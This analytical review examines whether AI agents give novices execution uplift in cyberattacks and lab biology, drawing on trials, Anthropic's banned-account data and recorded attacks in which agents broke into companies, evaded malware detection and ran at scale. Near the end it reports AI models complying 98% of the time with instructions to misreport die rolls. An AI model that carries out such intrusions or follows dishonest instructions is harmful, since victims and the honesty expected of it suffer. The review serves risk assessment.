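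A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the code may have made no difference, though it probably helped modestly.

Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever help they get. The help fell between advice and execution. A model had written the tool, but the novice, much like the script kiddies of the 1990s, still had to run it and work out what to do if it failed.

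The studies in which expertise helped all used models from 2025, and a person usually had to steer them. RAND's follow-up used newer models on challenges that turned out to be well within their reach, and steering hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that skill matters near the limit of what an agent can do alone. A novice and an expert with the same agent both succeed on an easy enough target, but on a somewhat harder one the expert can rescue an agent that the novice would leave stuck. Each better model raises that limit and removes some of the expert's advantage.

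### Harder targets

AI agents can now carry out much more of an attack than they used to. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, a corporate network that took 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that took 7. Each doubling of the computing a model used during an attempt improved its performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker can buy more computing without knowing anything about security, so to that extent money can replace skill.

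In December 2026 two OpenAI models broke into a much more difficult target without human help. The target was a hardened simulation of a company network in which AISI had planted no route of attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and describes the network as the most difficult that AISI had built.

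This test largely answers the objection that agents succeed only where the designer of an exercise has left them a way in. But it measures what the models can do, and a novice might get less out of them than AISI's specialists do. Hardening a network is also different from having staff who detect and remove intruders.

Nobody seems to have published a large trial that gives novices agents of this strength. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) comes closer than most, with a case study of how an agentic security framework affects a novice's entry into CTFs. A case study can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not what share of beginners would succeed.

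### Novices in a biology laboratory

A large trial in biology used real novices but tested a different kind of help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had internet access, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

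The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They received training in safety and in using AI, but none in laboratory technique.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant. The AI group had its largest advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and this difference was significant.

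Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against any benefit. Active Site, which ran the trial, draws the same conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

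The models had looked much more useful on written tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But to use a correct answer in this trial, people had to handle the liquids, keep the cells free of contamination and notice when something looked wrong. The models could comment on photographs, which 60% of the AI group uploaded, but they couldn't do the physical work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it showed them what the work looks like.

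The trial therefore tested information uplift but not execution uplift. Its closest counterpart in computing is RAND's trial with chatbots, which also found little effect on whether novices finished. In RAND's follow-up, an agent did the work, and the result changed completely. Nobody has run the equivalent follow-up in biology, which would need laboratory machines as well as an agent.

Even as a test of information uplift, the trial reflects the weaknesses of mid-2025 models. In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It describes one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having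 requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the physical stage was 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count. The new figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Bad advice was clearly part of the problem, though, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might find more uplift.

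AI already helps novices a great deal with biological work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which, across eight sets of such tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The review also describes early examples of AI carrying out physical work. In three experiments, a liquid-handling robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model to assemble DNA, and the DNA had the expected sequences. Another system used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand, and could detect its own procedural errors. Each system worked in a laboratory that specialists had equipped, and did a limited part of what the novices attempted over eight weeks. To find out whether such systems can replace laboratory skill, researchers would have to give them to novices and see how many finish the whole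 sequence of tasks.

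## What recorded attacks show about the skill of the people behind them

Real attackers pick their own victims, give up when they like and have to avoid the police, whereas in the experiments researchers chose the targets and nobody risked arrest. Most of what is known about how real attackers use AI comes from the activity that AI companies can see on their own services and from files that careless attackers leave on servers where other people find them.

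### The accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify what the user did under MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

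Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. The second figure may be low because experienced attackers preferred to do that part themselves, or because inexperienced ones never got that far.

Guru and colleagues also rated each account with Anthropic's risk score for misuse. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, but requests shifted slightly from building tools towards work inside victims' networks. More people with low or moderate skill asked for help with live operations. Skill was only weakly related to the risk score. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous activity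 without having to become more skilled.

They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If the mix of users hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to turn 33% into 56%. That is a lot, so detection probably isn't the whole explanation. But the models also improved during the year, and a better model can contribute more to the harm, which raises a user's score even if the user asks for nothing new.

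The accounts Anthropic banned can't show how many attackers there are or how skilled they are on average. This sample leaves out people who used another company's model, ran a downloaded one or attacked without AI. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't detect, and skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection.

Criminal forums provide a sample that doesn't depend on one company's detection. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of forum posts to examine, among other questions, whether AI tools help new or existing users learn cybercrime skills. The posts can include people who tried AI and gave up on it, but they are better evidence of what people think about AI than of what they have managed to do with it.

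### Four operators and what they already knew

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals. It warns that it picked its most notable cases, not typical ones.

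Labour and tools are different from skill. If an expert who once needed ten colleagues now works alone because AI has replaced them, the attacker is just as skilled as before. To support the headline claim, Anthropic needs cases in which the person in charge lacked the expertise.

The state espionage operator was clearly skilled. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that link this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group aligned with the Russian state. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, military bodies and drone manufacturers. When a security product detected the operator's malicious software, agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. The human stepped in mainly to improve the workflows. Here, agents helped people who could already do the work do more of it. This could still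 hurt defenders, who used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a tool.

Another operation came from a Chinese-speaking group that included two students. Both attended a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the two students only as undergraduates, which makes them sound like beginners.

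The group targeted about 50 organisations and kept agents searching for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Without AI, two students would probably have needed years more experience or a much larger team to do this. AI seems to have made them more capable, but they already had some training and were far from unskilled.

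Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, operators like these may often leave the details to the AI and not understand the systems they have entered.

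That fits the headline claim better than the espionage case does. But Anthropic calls the people behind these opportunistic attacks "advanced threat actors", and they knew how to run a criminal business. One operated a shop for stolen payment cards. Another claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay for useful findings, so this person was probably competent, unless the AI found the flaws.

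The hardest case to judge is that of a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. Working alone in the spring of 2026, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, got inside at least 14, and combined stolen records into a service for searching by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into the equivalent of an advanced hacking group, but it gives little evidence of what the person knew beforehand.

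Anyone who built all this unaided would be a good software engineer, but Claude helped, so the finished product is poor evidence of the person's own skill. Anthropic similarly says that investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to tell who is behind it. For the same reason, a sophisticated operation can't show that its operator was unsophisticated. The four cases are good evidence that AI can replace a team, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the team leader's expertise.

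### Two attackers with little skill

The evidence is better when researchers could read what the attacker typed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes how researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which the attacker, a beginner, used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The attacker often typed only a vague request such as "recon this". The agent then researched the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability he seemed to lack. This is execution uplift in real attacks, and here the headline claim holds for the break-ins themselves.

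The attacker left records that revealed his identity. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS. In one session he had asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. In another he confirmed his home internet address while investigating whether somebody had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

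He may not have made any money either. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, and he eventually got it to suggest ways of profiting from the break-ins. According to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, he also tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that he sold data or stole funds.

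Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group compromised more than 600 firewalls (devices that control the traffic into and out of a network) in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, rates the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium. The firewalls' owners had left them reachable from the internet with weak passwords, so the attacker got in without exploiting a flaw in the devices.

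AI wrote the attack plans and so many different tools that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team was behind them. In several organisations the attacker then stole complete databases of login details and tried to reach the backup systems, which is often an early step in a ransomware attack.

Nearly everything the attacker tried beyond the simplest attacks failed. The AI gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a system differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". When defences were good, the attacker moved on to another target. AWS could reconstruct this because the attacker had stored the plans, victims' data and stolen credentials unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

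The two attackers may have differed less in skill than in how they used AI. The firewall attacker relied heavily on AI for plans and ready-made tools, so when a plan failed, a human had to come up with another. The beginner had an agent do this instead. RAND found the same contrast between novices with chatbots and an agent working alone. The comparison between the two attackers is imperfect because nobody has reported how well the 14 companies defended themselves.

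### Skills that still matter

These cases suggest that a lack of skill still limits attackers in five areas: operational security, judging what is valuable, getting paid, coping with active defence and building the scaffold.

Operational security seems to be the clearest gap in the unskilled attackers' abilities, though the evidence is biased because researchers learned about both attackers from files they had exposed. A novice who hid well wouldn't appear in such records. The cases therefore show that an agent doesn't automatically keep its user safe, but not that most novices get caught. Experienced criminals make similar mistakes. The ShinyHunters affiliate with the card shop exposed a server's address and several access tokens.

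An agent's mistakes can also expose an attack. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who controlled an agent through a messaging app. The operation came to light when the agent mistakenly exposed its own working files. An attacker who doesn't know what the agent is doing is unlikely to notice such an error in time.

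People still make most of the decisions about which targets to choose, which data matter and whether the AI's results are real. In the cases that Anthropic investigated, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

Some of the best evidence on this kind of judgement comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of AI logs and other files that attackers left behind. One person was building a system to send bulk email. His programming skills were too weak to write it himself, but he understood the email business well. He gave the AI orders as brief as "u do it", and it built most of the system, with many faults. His knowledge of email let him catch errors. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, he found that implausible and told the AI to investigate.

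Other people in the logs lacked such knowledge. Some apparent novices hoped to earn rewards for reporting security flaws. They asked the AI to find critical flaws of every kind at once, and urged it to "be creative" when the results disappointed them. Talos expects such reports to be worth little, because the submitters can't answer questions about them unless their agents can.

Getting paid takes contacts and experience that the two unskilled attackers may not have had. AWS reports no ransom from the firewall campaign, and the beginner needed Claude to explain what he could do with his stolen data. The ShinyHunters affiliates already had ways to resell data and an established method of extortion. Mining cryptocurrency on hacked machines avoids this difficulty because the payments go straight to a digital wallet. One attacker whom Cisco Talos rated as intermediate had as many as 582 machines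 doing this. Talos couldn't connect the AI conversations it recovered to the building of that operation, so the case isn't evidence that AI solved the problem of getting paid.

The skill that the firewall attacker most clearly lacked was coping with active defence. Updated software and closed connections stopped this attacker without a human defender having to respond. The espionage operator had automated part of this skill by having agents rewrite software that had been detected, but that workflow came from an experienced team. Less skilled attackers could also benefit from it if somebody packages it for general use. Security staff who watch the network, change passwords and disconnect machines are harder to overcome than a product that only checks whether it recognises a file, and the records rarely show how agents fare against such staff.

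In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. The attacker received the maximum risk score of 100, although many medium-risk users had used a similar number of techniques. According to Guru and colleagues, this attacker differed from the others in having a scaffold that let the model choose its own next steps. They expected the ability to build scaffolds to become the main difference between more and less dangerous attackers.

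### Scaffolds that anyone can download

Within months, attackers no longer had to build their own scaffolding. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Several of the operations it disrupted, including the hacktivist's, used these frameworks.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains why AI agents could change who carries out attacks. Older hacking tools were useful only to people who knew how to run them and interpret the output. Agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to use such tools, or even to develop them. The paper argues that nobody can now say how large or how skilled the group of potential users is.

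In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge was able to watch attackers at work after finding about two dozen installations of Cairn, a free AI platform, that they had accidentally left open to the internet. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the most active attacker, a Chinese-speaking hacker. From 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in four countries and succeeded at over 100 companies. Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each success.

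The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in took the agents around 23 hours, and they did what the firewall attacker couldn't. When they found no weakness in one large company's main public application, they searched related systems, found a subtle flaw in one and worked on it for hours until they reported success. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, said the agents' solution was "not script kiddie stuff."

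The number of victims doesn't show how much damage the hacker did. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The machinery maker Deere saw no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Breaking into a company's website may not bring a hacker close to anything the company needs to protect.

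Attackers who download a scaffold seem to avoid most of the skilled work of building one. Running it takes less skill than building it, but still some. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says attackers can use downloadable models that are cheaper than the leading commercial ones but may be harder to set up. About two dozen Cairn users installed the platform but failed to hide it, so a free scaffold evidently doesn't come with good operational security.

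The hacker's short instructions also included preferred methods of intrusion. A complete novice wouldn't have had any preferences, though they could have asked a chatbot for some. The agents did nearly all the work, but the person who started them probably knew something about hacking.

### Volume in place of skill

An attacker who will accept any victim can make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. The firewall attacker did this by moving on whenever a system proved difficult. Four other campaigns left records of how many targets they tried and how many attacks succeeded. In one of them, a French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research into a system for stealing login details. Talos rated this operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate attacker.

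| Campaign | Targets | Breached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking operator, from Cisco Talos | 9,180 | 54 | 0.6% |
| Agent that exposed its own files, from CybersecAsia | Over 460 | At least 3 | About 0.7% |
| Cairn user, from Claims Journal | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | About 8% |
| Hacktivist, from Anthropic | 42 | At least 14 | About 33% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a target might be a single machine that a program scanned once or an organisation that agents worked on for days. But they do show that an attacker needs little success if attempts are cheap. The Cairn user could afford to fail eleven times out of twelve because each website cost roughly $4.

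Attacking many targets is less useful to an attacker who wants a particular victim. The hacktivist cared about one political movement and couldn't switch to easier targets in other fields, yet still got into a third of the organisations. That makes this case more impressive than the larger ones, and the operator's own skill is also least certain here.

### Faster attackers or new ones

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published in spring 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI mostly adds "speed, volume, and noise" to operations that attackers were already running. It cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, and points out that most of them relied on familiar methods.

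On this view, mid-level attackers gain the most from AI. States already had the capabilities AI offers, and beginners often can't recognise a model's mistakes. Mid-level groups know enough to check and use the output, and previously lacked only the staff to work at scale. CSIS calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and gives the example of a capable operator who used AI tools to breach nine Mexican government agencies but personally directed every stage.

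Russian-speaking extortionists broke into seven organisations with the help of an AI coding tool. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes an investigator's estimate that the tool made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". Many of their commands failed at first, and they had to refine their instructions. Talos concluded from its much larger collection of logs that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices struggled to get beyond building the tools for an attack, according to Axios' summary of the finding in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

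The Talos finding may overstate how much skill matters, because the researchers judged people's skill from the same files that recorded their results. They rated the French-speaking operator's programming partly by faults in the software, much of which AI had written. An agent's performance can therefore make its user look more or less skilled, so skill and success would tend to go together even if skill made no difference. Skill probably does matter, though, since Talos had independent evidence of people's skill in some cases, such as when they asked how to run code they had just received.

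The argument from familiar methods also has a gap, because people who couldn't use those methods before may now be able to. The beginner with 14 victims used techniques that professionals would recognise, but it seems he couldn't have carried out the attacks without an agent. Anthropic agrees that none of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique. CSIS itself accepts that AI may "expand who is able to execute these attacks", which would increase the number of capable actors, not just the speed of attacks.

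The CSIS claim that a human directs every stage of an attack has held up less well, because later attacks do not fit it. In July 2026, a few months after CSIS published its analysis, investigators documented what Happe and colleagues describe as the first ransomware operation that an AI model performed entirely by itself. In September, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that an agent-driven campaign had breached 25 companies and taken at least 600,000 credit card records. The Cairn campaign began the same month.

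The recorded attacks don't settle whether AI is creating new attackers, though. Nobody has reported who the Cairn user is or how skilled they were before using it. If they were already a professional, AI made an existing attacker much more productive. If they had only read about hacking, AI enabled a new attacker to target over 100 companies, and the other installations Fagerland found may have belonged to several more new attackers.

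## Whether the people who gain ability also have the intent

If agents make more people capable of attacks, the number of extra attacks depends on how many of those people want to carry one out. The example of the 1,000 people rests on the assumption that skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to be willing. Some writers think unskilled people are more likely to be willing, because the training that produces experts also keeps out most of the people who would misuse it.

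### The selection argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People need years to acquire a dangerous skill.
2. Those years filter out most people who would misuse the skill, or change their outlook.
3. Skilled people are therefore less willing to do harm than the general population.
4. A tool that removes the need for skill therefore gives ability to a more dangerous group.

Part of this question is much older than AI agents. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. He was thinking of people like Theodore Kaczynski, the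 mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and he thought it lucky that Kaczynski wasn't a molecular biologist.

Joy's fear requires only that some extreme people lack the knowledge they would need. Schneier also claims that experts are better behaved than other people. He writes that any doctor knows how to poison somebody and any bridge engineer knows how to bring down a bridge, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to the long process of acquiring such skills, which "also instills a moral and ethical code". People who have ability without skill are often outsiders, and no profession's rules bind them.

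In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei worries that AI will give a "disturbed loner" the same ability, which would break the correlation.

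Schneier thinks training changes people, while Amodei puts more weight on who completes it and what they stand to lose. Once AI supplies the ability, Amodei's view implies that the danger comes mainly from people with little to lose. Someone with a good job and a family has about as much to lose as a virologist, even if their ability came from an AI agent. Schneier's view implies a wider danger, because people who skipped the training have not absorbed its professional code.

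### How well the argument holds up

The claim that years of training filter out people with bad intent fits virology much better than computer intrusion. A virologist needs degrees and a place in a supervised laboratory. People can learn to break into computers at home as teenagers, often from forums whose members admire a successful attack, so their training may well make them more willing to do harm. If training in hacking filters out people with bad intent at all, it misses some, since the skilled attackers in the recorded cases included a state espionage team and criminals who sold stolen payment cards.

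Some people with long professional training have also carried out attacks. Besides Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had the technical skill to obtain the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He responds that such people are rare and become famous because they are so unusual.

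These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, for either side. Difficult attacks required skill, so the people who completed them would have been skilled even if unskilled people wanted to attack far more often. The fact that few doctors are murderers isn't strong evidence either, because murderers are rare in every occupation. To show that medical training makes the difference, Schneier would have to compare doctors with people who could kill just as easily but never had the training. Neither he nor Amodei makes such a comparison, so the negative correlation is a plausible guess.

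A reader who commented on Schneier's essay suggested that teachers also act as a filter, because they tend to fail students they consider dangerous. The reader cited a medical student in Rotterdam whose teachers considered him unfit and held back his diploma. He later murdered neighbours and a professor. The filter kept him out of medicine, but it didn't prevent the murders because he didn't need a medical education to commit them.

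That case points to a bigger difficulty for the argument, which is that simple means of killing are already common and very few people use them. The great majority of people without dangerous skills don't want to hurt anyone, and giving them an agent won't change that. Amodei calls a version of this the best objection he knows and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Even people who could carry out a biological attack may not choose to, because it might infect them, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't match the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months, and most disturbed people may not have that much patience, even with an AI to guide them.

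Amodei doesn't think this is enough protection. Motives can change for any reason or none, and committed terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have put great time and effort into an attack. The wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up across millions of people and several years.

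How much impatience protects against attacks depends on the kind of uplift people get. Amodei describes an AI that talks somebody through a long process, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. That is information uplift, and the person has to keep going for weeks or months. With execution uplift, the AI would do most of the work, so impatience would be much less of a safeguard. This has already happened in computer intrusion, where the Cairn user only had to start the agents.

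The disturbed loner is also unlikely to be the first to gain ability. Amodei believed models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering but not in biology to produce a biological weapon. Such people have also spent years in education, and many have careers to protect. If AI removes the skill requirement gradually, the first people to gain ability will resemble the experts, and the selection argument will apply fully only once the requirement has nearly gone. This is limited comfort, since Kaczynski belonged to that group.

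### Rare motives in a large population

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry without assuming anything about experts. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nearly everybody would have left this alone, but he thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, whether for revenge or extortion or out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

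Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He says their existence almost follows from the law of large numbers, given that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of having such a motive. The argument depends almost entirely on how large that chance is. If it is one in a million, 100 million capable people would include about 100 attackers, but if it is one in a billion, there would probably be none. Mathematics alone can't determine which figure is closer, but the rarity of mass murder with existing means suggests a low one. Bostrom also expects the number of attackers to depend on events, because after one such attack everybody would know that it was an option.

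How much a rare motive matters depends on how much harm the few people who have it can do. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities might survive in that world. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because a single group would be enough to destroy it.

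An ordinary break-in does limited damage, so a handful of people who want to destroy everything would add little to the harm from computer crime. Most of that harm comes from motives that many people share, such as money. Bostrom similarly distinguishes dangers that need an attacker with very unusual values from dangers that arise because money, status and convenience appeal to nearly everyone. The selection argument is about unusual people, but what would tempt a fairly ordinary person matters more for computer intrusion, and that can change a great deal.

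### What cheaper attacks do to intent

Intent depends partly on expected gain and effort, and agents change both. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley used expected gain to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite poor security. They argued that attacks on a large population have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks therefore never happen, even though they would work on some people.

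Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that require effort for each one. An attacker who has to work on each victim reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims who are visibly wealthier than average. Everyone else is fairly safe from such attackers.

Agents weaken this protection because they do the work on each victim. Suppose a break-in takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time and succeeds one time in ten. It is profitable only if the victim is worth more than $20,000 to the attacker. If an agent can make the attempt for $20 with the same chance of success, the victim only has to be worth more than $200. The Cairn user spent about $50 per successful break-in and could have recovered that from almost any business, given a way to turn access into money.

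Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the cases in its September 2026 report. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took so much effort, but Anthropic says many more companies may now come under attack. One Russian-speaking attacker who had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

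Fraud seems to be changing in the same way. Shao describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while hired workers handled the live video calls that made the service look genuine. Previously, a person had to keep up the conversation with each victim, so it was worth doing only for promising ones.

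All of these people were already willing to attack or deceive someone. The cases show that lower costs give existing attackers a wider choice of victims, but they are much weaker evidence about whether lower costs turn other people into attackers. An agent's low price also doesn't reduce the risk of arrest, which may be what deters most people.

Some newcomers may become committed only after they have started. Part of the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial was greater motivation to continue. Beginners will probably give up if they get nowhere on the first evening, but they may come back the next day if they manage to break into something. RAND's participants had permission to attack their targets, though, so their persistence shows an interest in solving puzzles, not a willingness to commit crimes.

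An agent can also make persistence unnecessary for the attacker, because it can work through many of the failed attempts that used to frustrate and discourage people. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates gave Claude broad objectives and, when an approach failed, told it to keep trying others until one succeeded.

### Delegation and moral restraint

People also hold back because they don't like to think of themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine weakens this restraint. In the first study, 597 people played a die-rolling game. Each participant saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported, so an honest person would expect about 35 cents in total and someone who always reported a six would get 60.

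The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. People who used the machine instructed it in one of three ways, which differed in how explicitly they had to ask for a lie.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
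| A machine that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting a six | About 50% |
| A machine that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of machine was on offer, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first study. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

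The researchers in the first study assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the groups' members can't explain the result. People from the same population were almost all honest or mostly dishonest depending on how they gave the orders. This is strong evidence that intent isn't a fixed trait, at least for minor wrongdoing. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because it let people ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

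The largest effect may not apply to today's agents, because people instruct them in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Independent raters put the share at 40%. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to.

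When told to cheat fully, human agents often refused and reported the rolls honestly, although the experiment paid them to comply. The AI models mostly complied, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing so 98% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 doing so 79% of the time. Warnings against dishonesty reduced compliance, and an explicit ban placed after the user's instructions worked best. These models are now old, and RAND's participants found that newer ones refuse some requests for help with hacking.

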